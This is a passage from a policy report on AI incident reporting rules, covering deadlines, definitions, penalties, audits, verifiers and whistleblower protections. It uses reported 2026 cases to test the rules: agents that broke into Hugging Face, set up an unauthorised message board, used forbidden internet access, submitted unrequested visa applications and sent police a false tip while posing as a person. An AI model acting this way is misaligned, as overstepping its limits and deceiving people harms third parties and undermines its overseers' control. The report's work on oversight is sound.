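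SB 53 gives a company 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, her office described its deadline as 72 hours after a company determines that an incident has occurred. The FRONTIER Act would also allow 72 hours, but starting when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk to life, the developer would have 24 hours from discovery to tell a law enforcement agency.

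Whether a deadline runs from determination or from reasonable belief can matter more than a day or two in its length. A company that must report only what it has determined can investigate before the reporting period starts. If reasonable belief is enough, the period can start while staff are still checking, so the company cannot gain time by investigating slowly.

European deadlines vary with the harm. Article 73 of the AI Act, which concerns high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring, allows 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires only that developers report without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets the same three periods for these models and adds a fourth, of 5 days, for serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code, each period starts when the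 developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If the victim notices a break-in first, it may be public before the period starts.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) objects to short deadlines that assume a company has finished its analysis. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It warns that such deadlines produce premature, unreliable reports or impose unrealistic burdens. Anthropic's July explanation, which turned out to be wrong about the cause, supports the warning.

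The forum's objection applies mainly to reports that must explain an incident rather than just announce it. The FRONTIER Act requires a report to give at least the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company could supply all of that in 72 hours without knowing why the model acted as it did. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation, and the objection would apply if the first report had to give the root cause.

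A brief first notice is useful mainly if a fuller account must follow. The Code of Practice commits its signatories to update an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. SB 53 allows but does not require a company to amend its report. The FRONTIER Act would create a channel for amending reports "as necessary" but set no deadline. Anthropic chose to publish its September correction, and if it had filed its July explanation under either American text, it would have faced no fixed deadline for replacing it.

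### Three incidents under each rule

Whether the Hugging Face intrusion, the visa applications and the false police tip count as incidents depends heavily on the definition. None of them killed or injured anyone, so most of SB 53's categories do not apply. None approached the scale of a catastrophic risk either.

The remaining category is deception of the developer. The unauthorised message board that OpenAI's agents built and used to communicate comes closest. But OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had used deceptive techniques against the company and their conduct had shown a material increase in catastrophic risk. California officials concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The model that contacted the Philadelphia police posed as a person with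 information, but the category covers only deception of the developer.

European rules treat the intrusion differently. It did little obvious damage to property, so it might not have been a serious incident under the AI Act's text alone. But it was plainly a cyberattack, and the Code of Practice covers serious cyberattacks. OpenAI connected the attack to its models on 20 July, so an initial report would have been due by 25 July. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that the company did notify EU authorities. OpenAI would have had grounds to dispute whether the duty to report extended to its unreleased prototype, because the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. The visa applications and the police tip caused none of the listed harms and breached nobody's security.

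Under the FRONTIER Act, whether the intrusion had to be reported depends on what "loss of control" means. The term could cover any case in which a model breaks the limits its developer set, or only cases in which the developer can no longer stop the model. The intrusion easily fits the broad reading and arguably fits the narrow one too, because OpenAI could not stop an attack it did not know about. OpenAI's report would have been due by 23 July.

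The broad reading would also have made the first report due much earlier. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents with forbidden internet access in late May. If that gave the company a reasonable belief that it had lost control of a model, a report would have been due within 72 hours, more than five weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could have replied that the leaders who would file such a report did not know what the team had seen. The bill does not specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's, and many cases at large companies could depend on that.

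Even under the broad reading, it is debatable whether the visa applications and the police tip count as a loss of control. The models had internet access and used it for something nobody had asked for, which could also be seen as merely a badly performed task. A definition should settle such disputes in advance. NIST's definition comes closer to doing so because it refers to uninstructed actions that compromise the intended scope of a task. It also gives unauthorised communication with outside parties as an example, which describes the police tip well.

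Moran's bill would probably cover the intrusion, but whether it covered the other two events would depend on the thresholds the Commerce Department chose.

The following table applies every rule as if it had been in force at the time, counting from the day the developer linked its model to the event.

| Rule | Hugging Face intrusion (20 July) | Visa applications (late September) | False police tip (28 September) |
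|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably reportable, by 25 July | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Probably reportable, by 23 July | Unclear; if so, by 3 October at the latest | Unclear; if so, by 1 October |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably reportable, by 27 July | Depends on thresholds; if so, by 7 October at the latest | Depends on thresholds; if so, by 5 October |
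| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Control incident; voluntary, no deadline | Control incident; voluntary, no deadline | Control incident; voluntary, no deadline |
| White House demand | Disclose immediately | Disclose immediately | Disclose immediately |
| What the developer did | Told Hugging Face and the public by 21 July | Told the federal task force on 9 October | Told the police on 7 October and the task force on 9 October |

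Once OpenAI had made the connection, it announced its part sooner than any of the numerical deadlines would have required. A deadline running from 20 July would therefore have changed little, and a trigger that applied to the warning signs in May would have helped more. Anthropic would have missed both the 72-hour and the seven-day deadlines in October if its two incidents had qualified.

A company could report the 20 visa applications submitted in May and August as one incident, two or twenty. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count recurrences of the same failure among the field's open problems. The count matters to anyone who later compares companies or looks for trends. A single report covering all 20 would be the most useful for finding the cause, if it gave the number and dates of the submissions.

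### The time before discovery

Hoefer observes that the police tip involved at least three dates: when the incident occurred, when Anthropic detected it, and when Anthropic reported it. A deadline that runs from discovery would have covered only the nine days Anthropic took to tell the police after it found the tip, not the 72 days before.

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery can even favour the less attentive company. Suppose a law allows 72 hours from discovery, and two developers' models each send a false tip on 1 July. One developer checks its records daily, finds the tip the same day and reports it on 5 July, which breaks the law. The other checks its records once a quarter, finds the tip on 30 September and reports it the next day, which complies with the law even though the authorities hear almost three months later than they did from the first company.

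Other developers besides Anthropic have had long gaps. The TechRadar article says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach in May involving its Gemini model. Those figures combine detection, investigation and notification, so it is unclear which stage was slow. Regulators would have the same trouble with the reports the FRONTIER Act requires, because the listed contents include the date of the incident but not the date the company discovered it. Adding the discovery date would add almost no work for companies and would let officials see how long each one takes to detect incidents.

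Starting the clock when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred helps only if the company suspects something and delays, not if it never looked. A law could instead start the clock when a reasonably careful developer would have discovered the incident, but officials would then have to decide what reasonable care requires when monitoring methods are new and changing. Requiring the monitoring itself is more direct. OpenAI proposed something like this on 22 August, when it asked California to amend SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

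That proposal closely matches the Hugging Face intrusion and may be too narrow as a result. The visa applications and the police tip did not bypass any security controls, so a company could have met the new duty without looking for either.

Automated monitoring will also miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Outsiders can therefore speed up discovery if they know whom to tell. Hugging Face detected the break-in quickly but could not identify the model behind it. GovAI recommends tracing agents to their developers more reliably, which would let a victim contact the right company. This is likely to work better for an agent that strayed during an ordinary task than for one that is concealing its activity.

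### Harm or behaviour

A reporting trigger can be harm-based, applying once someone has suffered a specified injury or loss, or behaviour-based, applying once a model has acted in a specified way. The FRONTIER Act, a bill, and SB 53, California's law, define a critical safety incident in nearly identical terms except for the type of trigger. Because of that difference, the Hugging Face intrusion is probably reportable under the bill but not under SB 53.

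Harms are easier to recognise than loss of control. A company can establish that a person has died without interpreting a model's reasoning, but its staff can disagree for weeks about whether an agent evaded oversight or misunderstood its instructions. The Frontier Model Forum wants definitions tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm. It argues that a broad definition would generate so many reports that officials would overlook the serious ones, and that companies would interpret a vague definition in different ways. The forum's members are the companies that would have to file, and it published this argument in May 2026, before the summer's incidents became public. Even so, the uncertainty over loss of control supports its objection to vague definitions.

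A harm-based trigger is weak because the harm an agent does depends partly on luck. A model that submits an unwanted form to the State Department may have the same fault as one that submits an unwanted instruction to a hospital's computer system. If only the second case is reportable, the government learns of the fault after it has hurt someone. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that Governor Newsom had made a mistake in 2024 by vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted without a user's request. But OpenAI might have argued that the break-in did not demonstrably increase that risk.

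California has since obtained more information by other means. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). KPBS reported that the complaint alleges OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California said this was more than the company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

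The figure gives a first idea of how many reports a behaviour-based trigger might produce. An office with trained staff could handle eighty from one company, and even several hundred from the whole industry. The number could rise quickly, though, as companies run more agents for longer periods. A law could limit the number by covering only significant breaches of an operator's limits, as the NIST definition does, but someone would have to define "significant".

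The 80 events also show how a harm-based law can leave an overseer without information about incidents. As far as the public record shows, the state learned the number by investigating OpenAI after an attack that had already made headlines. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, concludes that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

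### The case for reporting near misses

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It notes in its September 2026 brief that several jurisdictions already require incident reports, yet the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had breached, and the developers themselves.

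The main argument for near-miss reports is that close calls often have the same causes as accidents and are more common. Suppose that in May an Anthropic model had found the State Department's live form, completed it and tried to submit it, and that only a dropped connection had kept it from reaching the government. An engineer who examined the attempt would have found the fault behind the actual applications, in time to prevent those in August. Unlike a single accident, many such reports could also show officials which safeguards repeatedly stop failures and which repeatedly come close to letting one through.

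The Frontier Model Forum accepts that near misses can matter for safety but thinks voluntary channels suit them better. It fears that a broad mandate would discourage companies from sharing early warnings, especially if telling a competitor about a problem created a duty to tell a regulator. Its members have had an agreement since March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and the forum says this has led to concrete improvements in safety and security. Legislators gain little from the agreement because, as of May 2026, the information was shared only among member companies and the forum was still exploring how to include governments.

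The October guidance also leaves the reporting of near misses voluntary. It asks companies to meet their legal reporting duties first and then to share information about control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should, where appropriate, give details to the public as early as feasible.

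Mandatory near-miss reporting is harder to apply to AI than to aviation because near misses are harder to identify. When two aircraft pass too close to each other, the event is easy to recognise. But an AI agent in a test may try a forbidden action thousands of times and be blocked each time, and it is unclear whether that counts as thousands of near misses, one, or just a safeguard working as intended. Sidhu and colleagues say that AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, and they treat the boundary between a near miss and an incident as unresolved. Even so, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, includes explicit coverage of near misses among its criteria for incident reporting.

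A company might have to file a prompt special report on any near miss that would have been a serious incident if one safeguard had failed, and give only counts and categories for the rest in its quarterly filing. Officials would avoid thousands of separate notices but could still see whether a type of failure was becoming more common.

### Who writes the definition

Congress has left the definition of a reportable incident to an agency before. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, passed in March 2022, requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, to report a serious cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred. They must report a ransom payment within 24 hours. But neither duty takes effect until CISA issues a final rule defining which organisations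 and incidents the law covers.

In April 2024 CISA proposed a rule that it estimated would cover more than 300,000 organisations. Industry groups objected that the agency had defined both the organisations and the incidents too broadly. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for a final version and moved its target to May 2026. A government shutdown then delayed public meetings on the subject, according to a headline in PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. In the spring of 2026, four years after Congress passed the law, its 72-hour reporting deadline was still not in force, and Tech Jack Solutions, a cybersecurity company, was telling businesses to prepare for "proposed" timelines.

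Moran's bill has the same structure, since the Commerce Department would set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. The rulemaking would probably move faster because it would cover a handful of companies rather than hundreds of thousands. But the subject is less settled. People had been classifying computer break-ins for decades before 2022, whereas federal agencies first defined a control incident in October 2026. NIST is still deciding how to categorize AI incidents. It plans to revise its main guide to incident response and may write one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

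California put its definition in the statute, which is why SB 53 could take effect within months of its passage. But the definition excluded the best-known AI incident of the law's first year, and only the legislature can change it. The FRONTIER Act would also put its definition in the statute. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving reports, but the bill gives that official no express power to revise the list of incidents.

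Congress could instead enact a working definition that applies from the start and authorise the regulator to amend it. The obvious candidate is NIST's definition of a control incident, which covers all three events compared above and which companies that follow the voluntary guidance will already be using. It excludes agents that an adversary has manipulated, so a companion category would have to cover them. The regulator would also have to give examples of what makes an uninstructed action significant.

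## Whether reports can be trusted: penalties, audits and protection for candour

Even a well-drafted reporting duty leaves the company to decide whether to comply honestly. In the simplest account of that decision, a developer gains by concealing an incident when:

cost of disclosure > probability of discovery × penalty for concealment

Disclosure can lose a company customers, expose it to lawsuits and delay its releases. Legislators can encourage candour by raising the penalty for concealment, making discovery more likely, or reducing these consequences for companies that come forward.

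### When concealment pays

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million, and an unreported incident has a 10 percent chance of being discovered. (These figures are invented.) If the law sets a single fine of at most $1 million, the expected fine is at most $100,000, so silence is far cheaper. Better detection would not change that, because even if discovery were certain, the fine would be at most $1 million.

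A fine of $1 million for each day the report is late grows for as long as the concealment lasts.

| Fine | Chance of discovery | Fine if discovered | Expected fine | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fine, capped at $1 million | 10% | $1 million | $0.1 million | Conceal |
| $1 million a day, discovery after 90 days | 10% | $90 million | $9 million | Conceal |
| $1 million a day, discovery after 300 days | 10% | $300 million | $30 million | Disclose |
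| $1 million a day, discovery after 90 days | 30% | $90 million | $27 million | Disclose |

With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the daily fine makes honesty cheaper only if the company expects any discovery to take more than 200 days. At 30 percent, 67 days is enough. Discovery usually leads to lost customers and lawsuits too, which the formula leaves out, but adding that $20 million to each fine does not change which choice is cheaper in any row.

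Daily fines encourage a company to report promptly, but they can also discourage it from confessing late. Suppose a developer has concealed an incident for 150 days and a new chief executive wants to report it. Confessing would cost $20 million plus up to $150 million in fines. If the company stays silent and has a 10 percent chance of being discovered on day 300, its expected cost is $32 million. The accumulated fines could therefore make silence the less expensive choice.

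California's SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation and does not expressly make it accrue daily. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act also caps the penalty at $1 million per violation but counts each day as a separate violation. The White House has demanded incident reports without specifying a penalty. Its Super Intelligence Force warned only that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

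The incidents of 2026 suggest that the chance of discovery can be low. Neither the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July nor the Philadelphia police had realised that Anthropic's models were involved. But Anthropic told them, although no law clearly required it, so the formula must be incomplete. Companies also care about their reputation with customers and officials, and any employee who knows about an incident might talk.

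### Lies in a required report

A penalty for failing to report does not cover a false report filed on time. The July text forbids developers from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression, but only in the public report that accompanies a model's release. Separate penalties apply to false information in the yearly registration and to material misstatements in the report that a very large developer files after an outside assessment. No such provision specifically covers incident reports or the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk. SB 53 is broader because it bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in general.

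General federal law fills much of the gap. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter before a federal agency. The maximum sentence is usually five years in prison. The law also covers concealing a material fact that a person had a legal duty to disclose, and a requirement to report incidents would create such a duty. Individuals can go to prison under this law, whereas a company's shareholders bear the cost of its fines.

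One such case began in the autumn of 2001, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was asking nuclear plant operators about cracks in their reactor lids. FirstEnergy's operating company, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, gave the commission misleading accounts of its past inspections and kept the reactor running until February 2002. In March, workers found that acid had eaten a hole through the lid's thick carbon steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining. In 2006 the company accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the commission, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries later convicted two former employees.

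The criminal law worked at Davis-Besse, but it took four years, and the reactor had already run for months on false assurances. Prosecutors must also prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone knew a statement was false, whereas in a civil case the government usually has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true. Congress could extend the FRONTIER Act's civil ban to every filing and keep the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception would protect a company that made a mistake like the one in Anthropic's July explanation.

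### Compliance audits and the December deadline

Audits make discovery more likely. The July text would require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own frontier AI framework. Neither party could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the result. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, although the company could forbid copying or require the work to be done on its premises. The auditor's report would list any material departures from the framework and assess the company's internal controls. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

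Because a framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, an auditor could trace a sample of warnings through the company's records. For example, if a framework required staff to tell a senior manager about any unexpected internet access, the auditor could check whether anyone had done so in a case like OpenAI's in May. But an auditor who checks only compliance has to pass a company that follows a weak framework.

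Audits will begin sooner under a voluntary arrangement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the September agreement between President Trump and six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December they met members of the Super Intelligence Force and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

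A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before an auditor has examined anything. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company's clean audit may involve much less work than another's. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. This could help directors learn about a problem that managers had hidden from them, but the accord is a poor substitute for a law that sends the findings to a regulator.

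Even a diligent auditor may struggle with the technical work. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

### Independent verification organisations

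The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to retain an independent verification organisation, a licensed private assessor. Assessment would be continuous and cover internal use, with a report at least every six months. Unlike a compliance auditor, the organisation could conclude that the framework itself is too weak.

The verifier would send each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The company would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to fix any weaknesses, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. The Under Secretary would receive that opinion within 30 days of the original report. If the verifier later found that one of its favourable conclusions no longer held, it would have seven days to file a correction. The Under Secretary could also order an extra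 assessment after a critical safety incident.

These provisions would make it harder to hide an incident for long, but the July text does not directly require verifiers to look for unreported ones. Verifiers can refer a violation to prosecutors only if it concerns the bill's verification section, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. A serious unreported incident might still appear in an assessment as a weakness in the company's controls. A short amendment could require verifiers to compare the company's incident reports with its internal records and report any omissions to the Under Secretary.

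Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verification model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can revise a law, while the government can revoke the licence of any whose work fails in practice. But companies would choose their own verifiers, so a verifier could win business by being lenient. Revocation is meant to deter this. Under the July text, a verifier would lose its licence if an AI model it had verified turned out to have inadequate risk controls, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That exception could encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing many minor weaknesses. The threat of lawsuits would do little to deter leniency, because the bill makes verifiers immune from claims over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

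An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors' honesty depends heavily on who pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accuracy. They were 80 percent less likely than auditors under the usual system to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited polluted less.

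The researchers changed several things at once, so their results do not isolate the effect of random assignment. Smoke from a chimney is also easier to measure than a model's tendency to exceed its instructions. Still, Congress could adopt central payment and random assignment without knowing how best to test a model. The July text instead lets the developer hire the auditor and leaves the rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary.

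Verification also does nothing if the company can ignore the result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). A paper she co-wrote also warns of capture, in which the overseer comes to serve the industry's interests. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model, but only when catastrophic risk is imminent. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to press for repairs before that point.

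### Government evaluators inside companies

Hashim and colleagues report that the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The government, not the developer, would choose these evaluators. They could see things that never appear in a report, such as a worried discussion among staff or an abandoned test. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), in which Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced an outline of the bill, quotes Jacobs as saying that no industry gets to police itself.

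Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed embedding independent evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Whether the evaluators work for the government or a private organisation affects whom they answer to, but may matter less for what they can find. That depends on whether they can search records freely and speak to junior staff without a manager present.

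The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and it moves them periodically so that they do not become too close to the operator. But at Davis-Besse, the inspectors on site did not recognise the corrosion either. An evaluator at an AI company would have a harder job because agents produce far more activity than one person can review, so access to the company's automated monitoring tools would matter as much as working on site. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, so evaluators would probably arrive after several new generations of models had been released.

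### Employees who speak up

Employees like those on the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in May might learn of a failure long before an auditor or regulator does.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 percent of the cases to light, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 82 percent of the cases where the employee was named, the employee alleged that they had been fired, pushed to resign or given a substantially different job. The study covers only frauds that became public, so it cannot show how many employees stayed silent.

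SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report violations of the law or substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed an odd message board might not qualify. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, update the employee who made a report monthly, and share disclosures with the company's officers and directors at least quarterly.

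An earlier draft of the federal bill would have established whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The July text has none, but it lets members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially to the Under Secretary, and an employee could presumably use that channel. The Under Secretary must review every report from a developer but may choose whether to review one from the public. An employee who reported that the company was concealing something could therefore lose their job without any official reading the warning. Congress could require review of every report from someone with inside knowledge and protect that person against retaliation, whatever their role in the company.

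### Candour and punishment

Stronger detection and penalties make it riskier to conceal problems, but also riskier to report them frankly. Engineers trying to prevent the next failure need to know which warnings staff missed and who decided to continue. Plaintiffs' lawyers and prosecutors want the same information to build a case. A company can respond with a report that is accurate and on time but omits these details, leaving little for others to learn from.

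In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California cites the company's own alleged admission about its 80 losses of control. That figure apparently came from an investigation, not a voluntary report, but the lawsuit could still lead lawyers at other companies to advise against counting such events, let alone telling a state about them.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for ways to handle this conflict in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They reviewed the literature and built a framework of seven design choices, such as whether reporting is mandatory and who learns the reporter's identity, which they used to classify each industry's reporting systems. They found that systems meant both to teach safety lessons and to hold companies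 accountable are rare, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. For example, someone who expects a fine is unlikely to report voluntarily to the agency that would impose it. A government that wants to achieve both goals may therefore need separate systems.

The study selected industries with well-developed reporting and compared how their systems work, but did not measure how many accidents each system prevented. It is therefore good evidence of which designs regulators have found workable, but weaker evidence that those designs would make AI safer.

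The July text puts both goals into one system. Developers would file incident reports confidentially with the Under Secretary, but any state attorney general who opted in would also receive them and could then sue the company under the same section of the bill. The text exempts verification reports, but not incident reports, from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on public access to government records. A company could still invoke the Act's general protection for confidential business information.

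### What aviation offers in return for a report

The United States set up its best-known voluntary reporting scheme for aviation after a crash that an earlier report might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

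The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, took it over as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened, and NASA staff remove the identifying details before adding the report to a public database. The FAA agrees not to use the reports in enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, it will still waive the penalty for a pilot who filed within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has a clean recent record.

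The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year. The FAA has added other voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, and Wei and Heim count at least eight. These reports come from individuals, whereas an AI developer is a company with lawyers and shareholders. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report would often fail to hide which one had filed it.

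The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme for companies is a closer comparison. An airline can generally avoid a fine if it reports its own violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation at once and agrees on a lasting repair. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used this programme to disclose that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on dozens of aircraft. The responsible FAA supervisor let it keep flying them for several more days. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, which held a hearing in April 2008. By then the FAA had proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. Although the airline had reported the problem, the programme protected the public only after the inspectors forced the FAA to enforce its own conditions.

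Three kinds of protection could encourage AI developers to report, and each takes something from someone else.

| Protection | What the company gains | Who gives something up | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing | Competitors, journalists and plaintiffs do not see the report | The public and other developers, unless officials pass on the lessons | Quarterly summaries under SB 53 |
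| Limits on use in court | Plaintiffs and regulators cannot use the report itself as evidence | Victims, who must prove their case from other records | The 2022 federal law on cyber incidents |
| Reduced penalty for early reporting | A smaller fine, or none | The government, which gives up part of a punishment | The FAA's disclosure programme for airlines |

Confidentiality does little to reassure a company if the official who receives its report can also sue it. The 2022 cyber incident law also keeps the report, and drafts made solely to prepare it, out of court. Ordinary business records remain available, so a company cannot shield a damaging log by attaching it to a report. The same distinction would suit AI, where the most important evidence is usually in logs that exist before anyone writes a report. Accident investigation boards have comparable rules on evidence.

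Reducing penalties is the most direct way to encourage the late confession in the invented example. If the law waived the $150 million in accumulated fines, reporting on day 150 would cost the company $20 million, compared with an expected $32 million for silence. But a full waiver available at any time would remove the reason to report promptly. The discount should shrink as the delay grows, but not so far that silence becomes cheaper again. A company should lose the discount if it leaves the danger in place or lies about the facts.

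A workable system would require companies to report serious incidents, penalise them for failing to do so, and give them a separate voluntary channel for near misses, run by an office without enforcement powers. The centres at NIST and the National Security Agency that already accept voluntary reports of control incidents could become that channel. Companies would have more reason to use it if Congress barred enforcement agencies from using the reports against them.

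### What a falling number of reports means

If a developer reports 60 incidents one year and 30 the next, its models may have become safer, or the developer may have become better at hiding incidents or stopped looking for them. A company that improves its monitoring will probably report more incidents at first, even if its models behave no worse. A legislature that praises companies for low numbers therefore gives them a reason to detect and report fewer incidents.

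Officials need a second source to tell these explanations apart. Wei and Heim cite research estimating that 91 percent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came from one central system, but at least ten others contributed. AI regulators could make a similar rough estimate. Suppose a company reports 40 incidents, and an auditor who searches independently finds 20, including 15 that the company reported. The company has reported three-quarters of what the auditor found, which suggests a total of about 53 incidents (40 divided by 0.75), or 13 unreported. If the auditor uses the company's own monitoring tools, both will tend to miss the same incidents, and the true total will be higher than this estimate.

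The number of reports also means little without a measure of activity. If a company doubles its agents' working hours and its incidents rise by half, its incident rate has fallen. Regulators could ask for agent hours in the quarterly filings, and could count how often a victim or an auditor found an incident before the company did.

### A target for spies

A collection of incident reports from every leading developer would show which safeguards fail and how, and foreign intelligence services would want it. Governments have failed to protect sensitive collections before. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held security assessments chemical plants were legally required to submit. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had copied the data.

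This objection is more about how the government stores reports than whether it should receive them. Spies can already target the developers, who hold the original records, but a central collection would let them steal records of every company's failures at once. The July text would restrict access to officials with a specific need to know, but it would also send incident reports to every state attorney general who opted in. That could put dozens of copies in offices with very different levels of security.

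A first notice can give the date, the type of event, the harm done and whether the danger continues, without explaining how a model got past a safeguard. The technical evidence can stay at the company, which would have a legal duty to preserve it, and government specialists could inspect it on site or over a secure connection. State attorneys general could receive the short notice and request more when they had a case to pursue.

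## How reports reach lawmakers and how committees demand more

Even an honest, securely stored report may never reach a legislator. SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act all send developers' incident reports to an executive agency. Legislators see only what the law requires the agency to pass on or what the agency chooses to share.

### From the agency to the legislature

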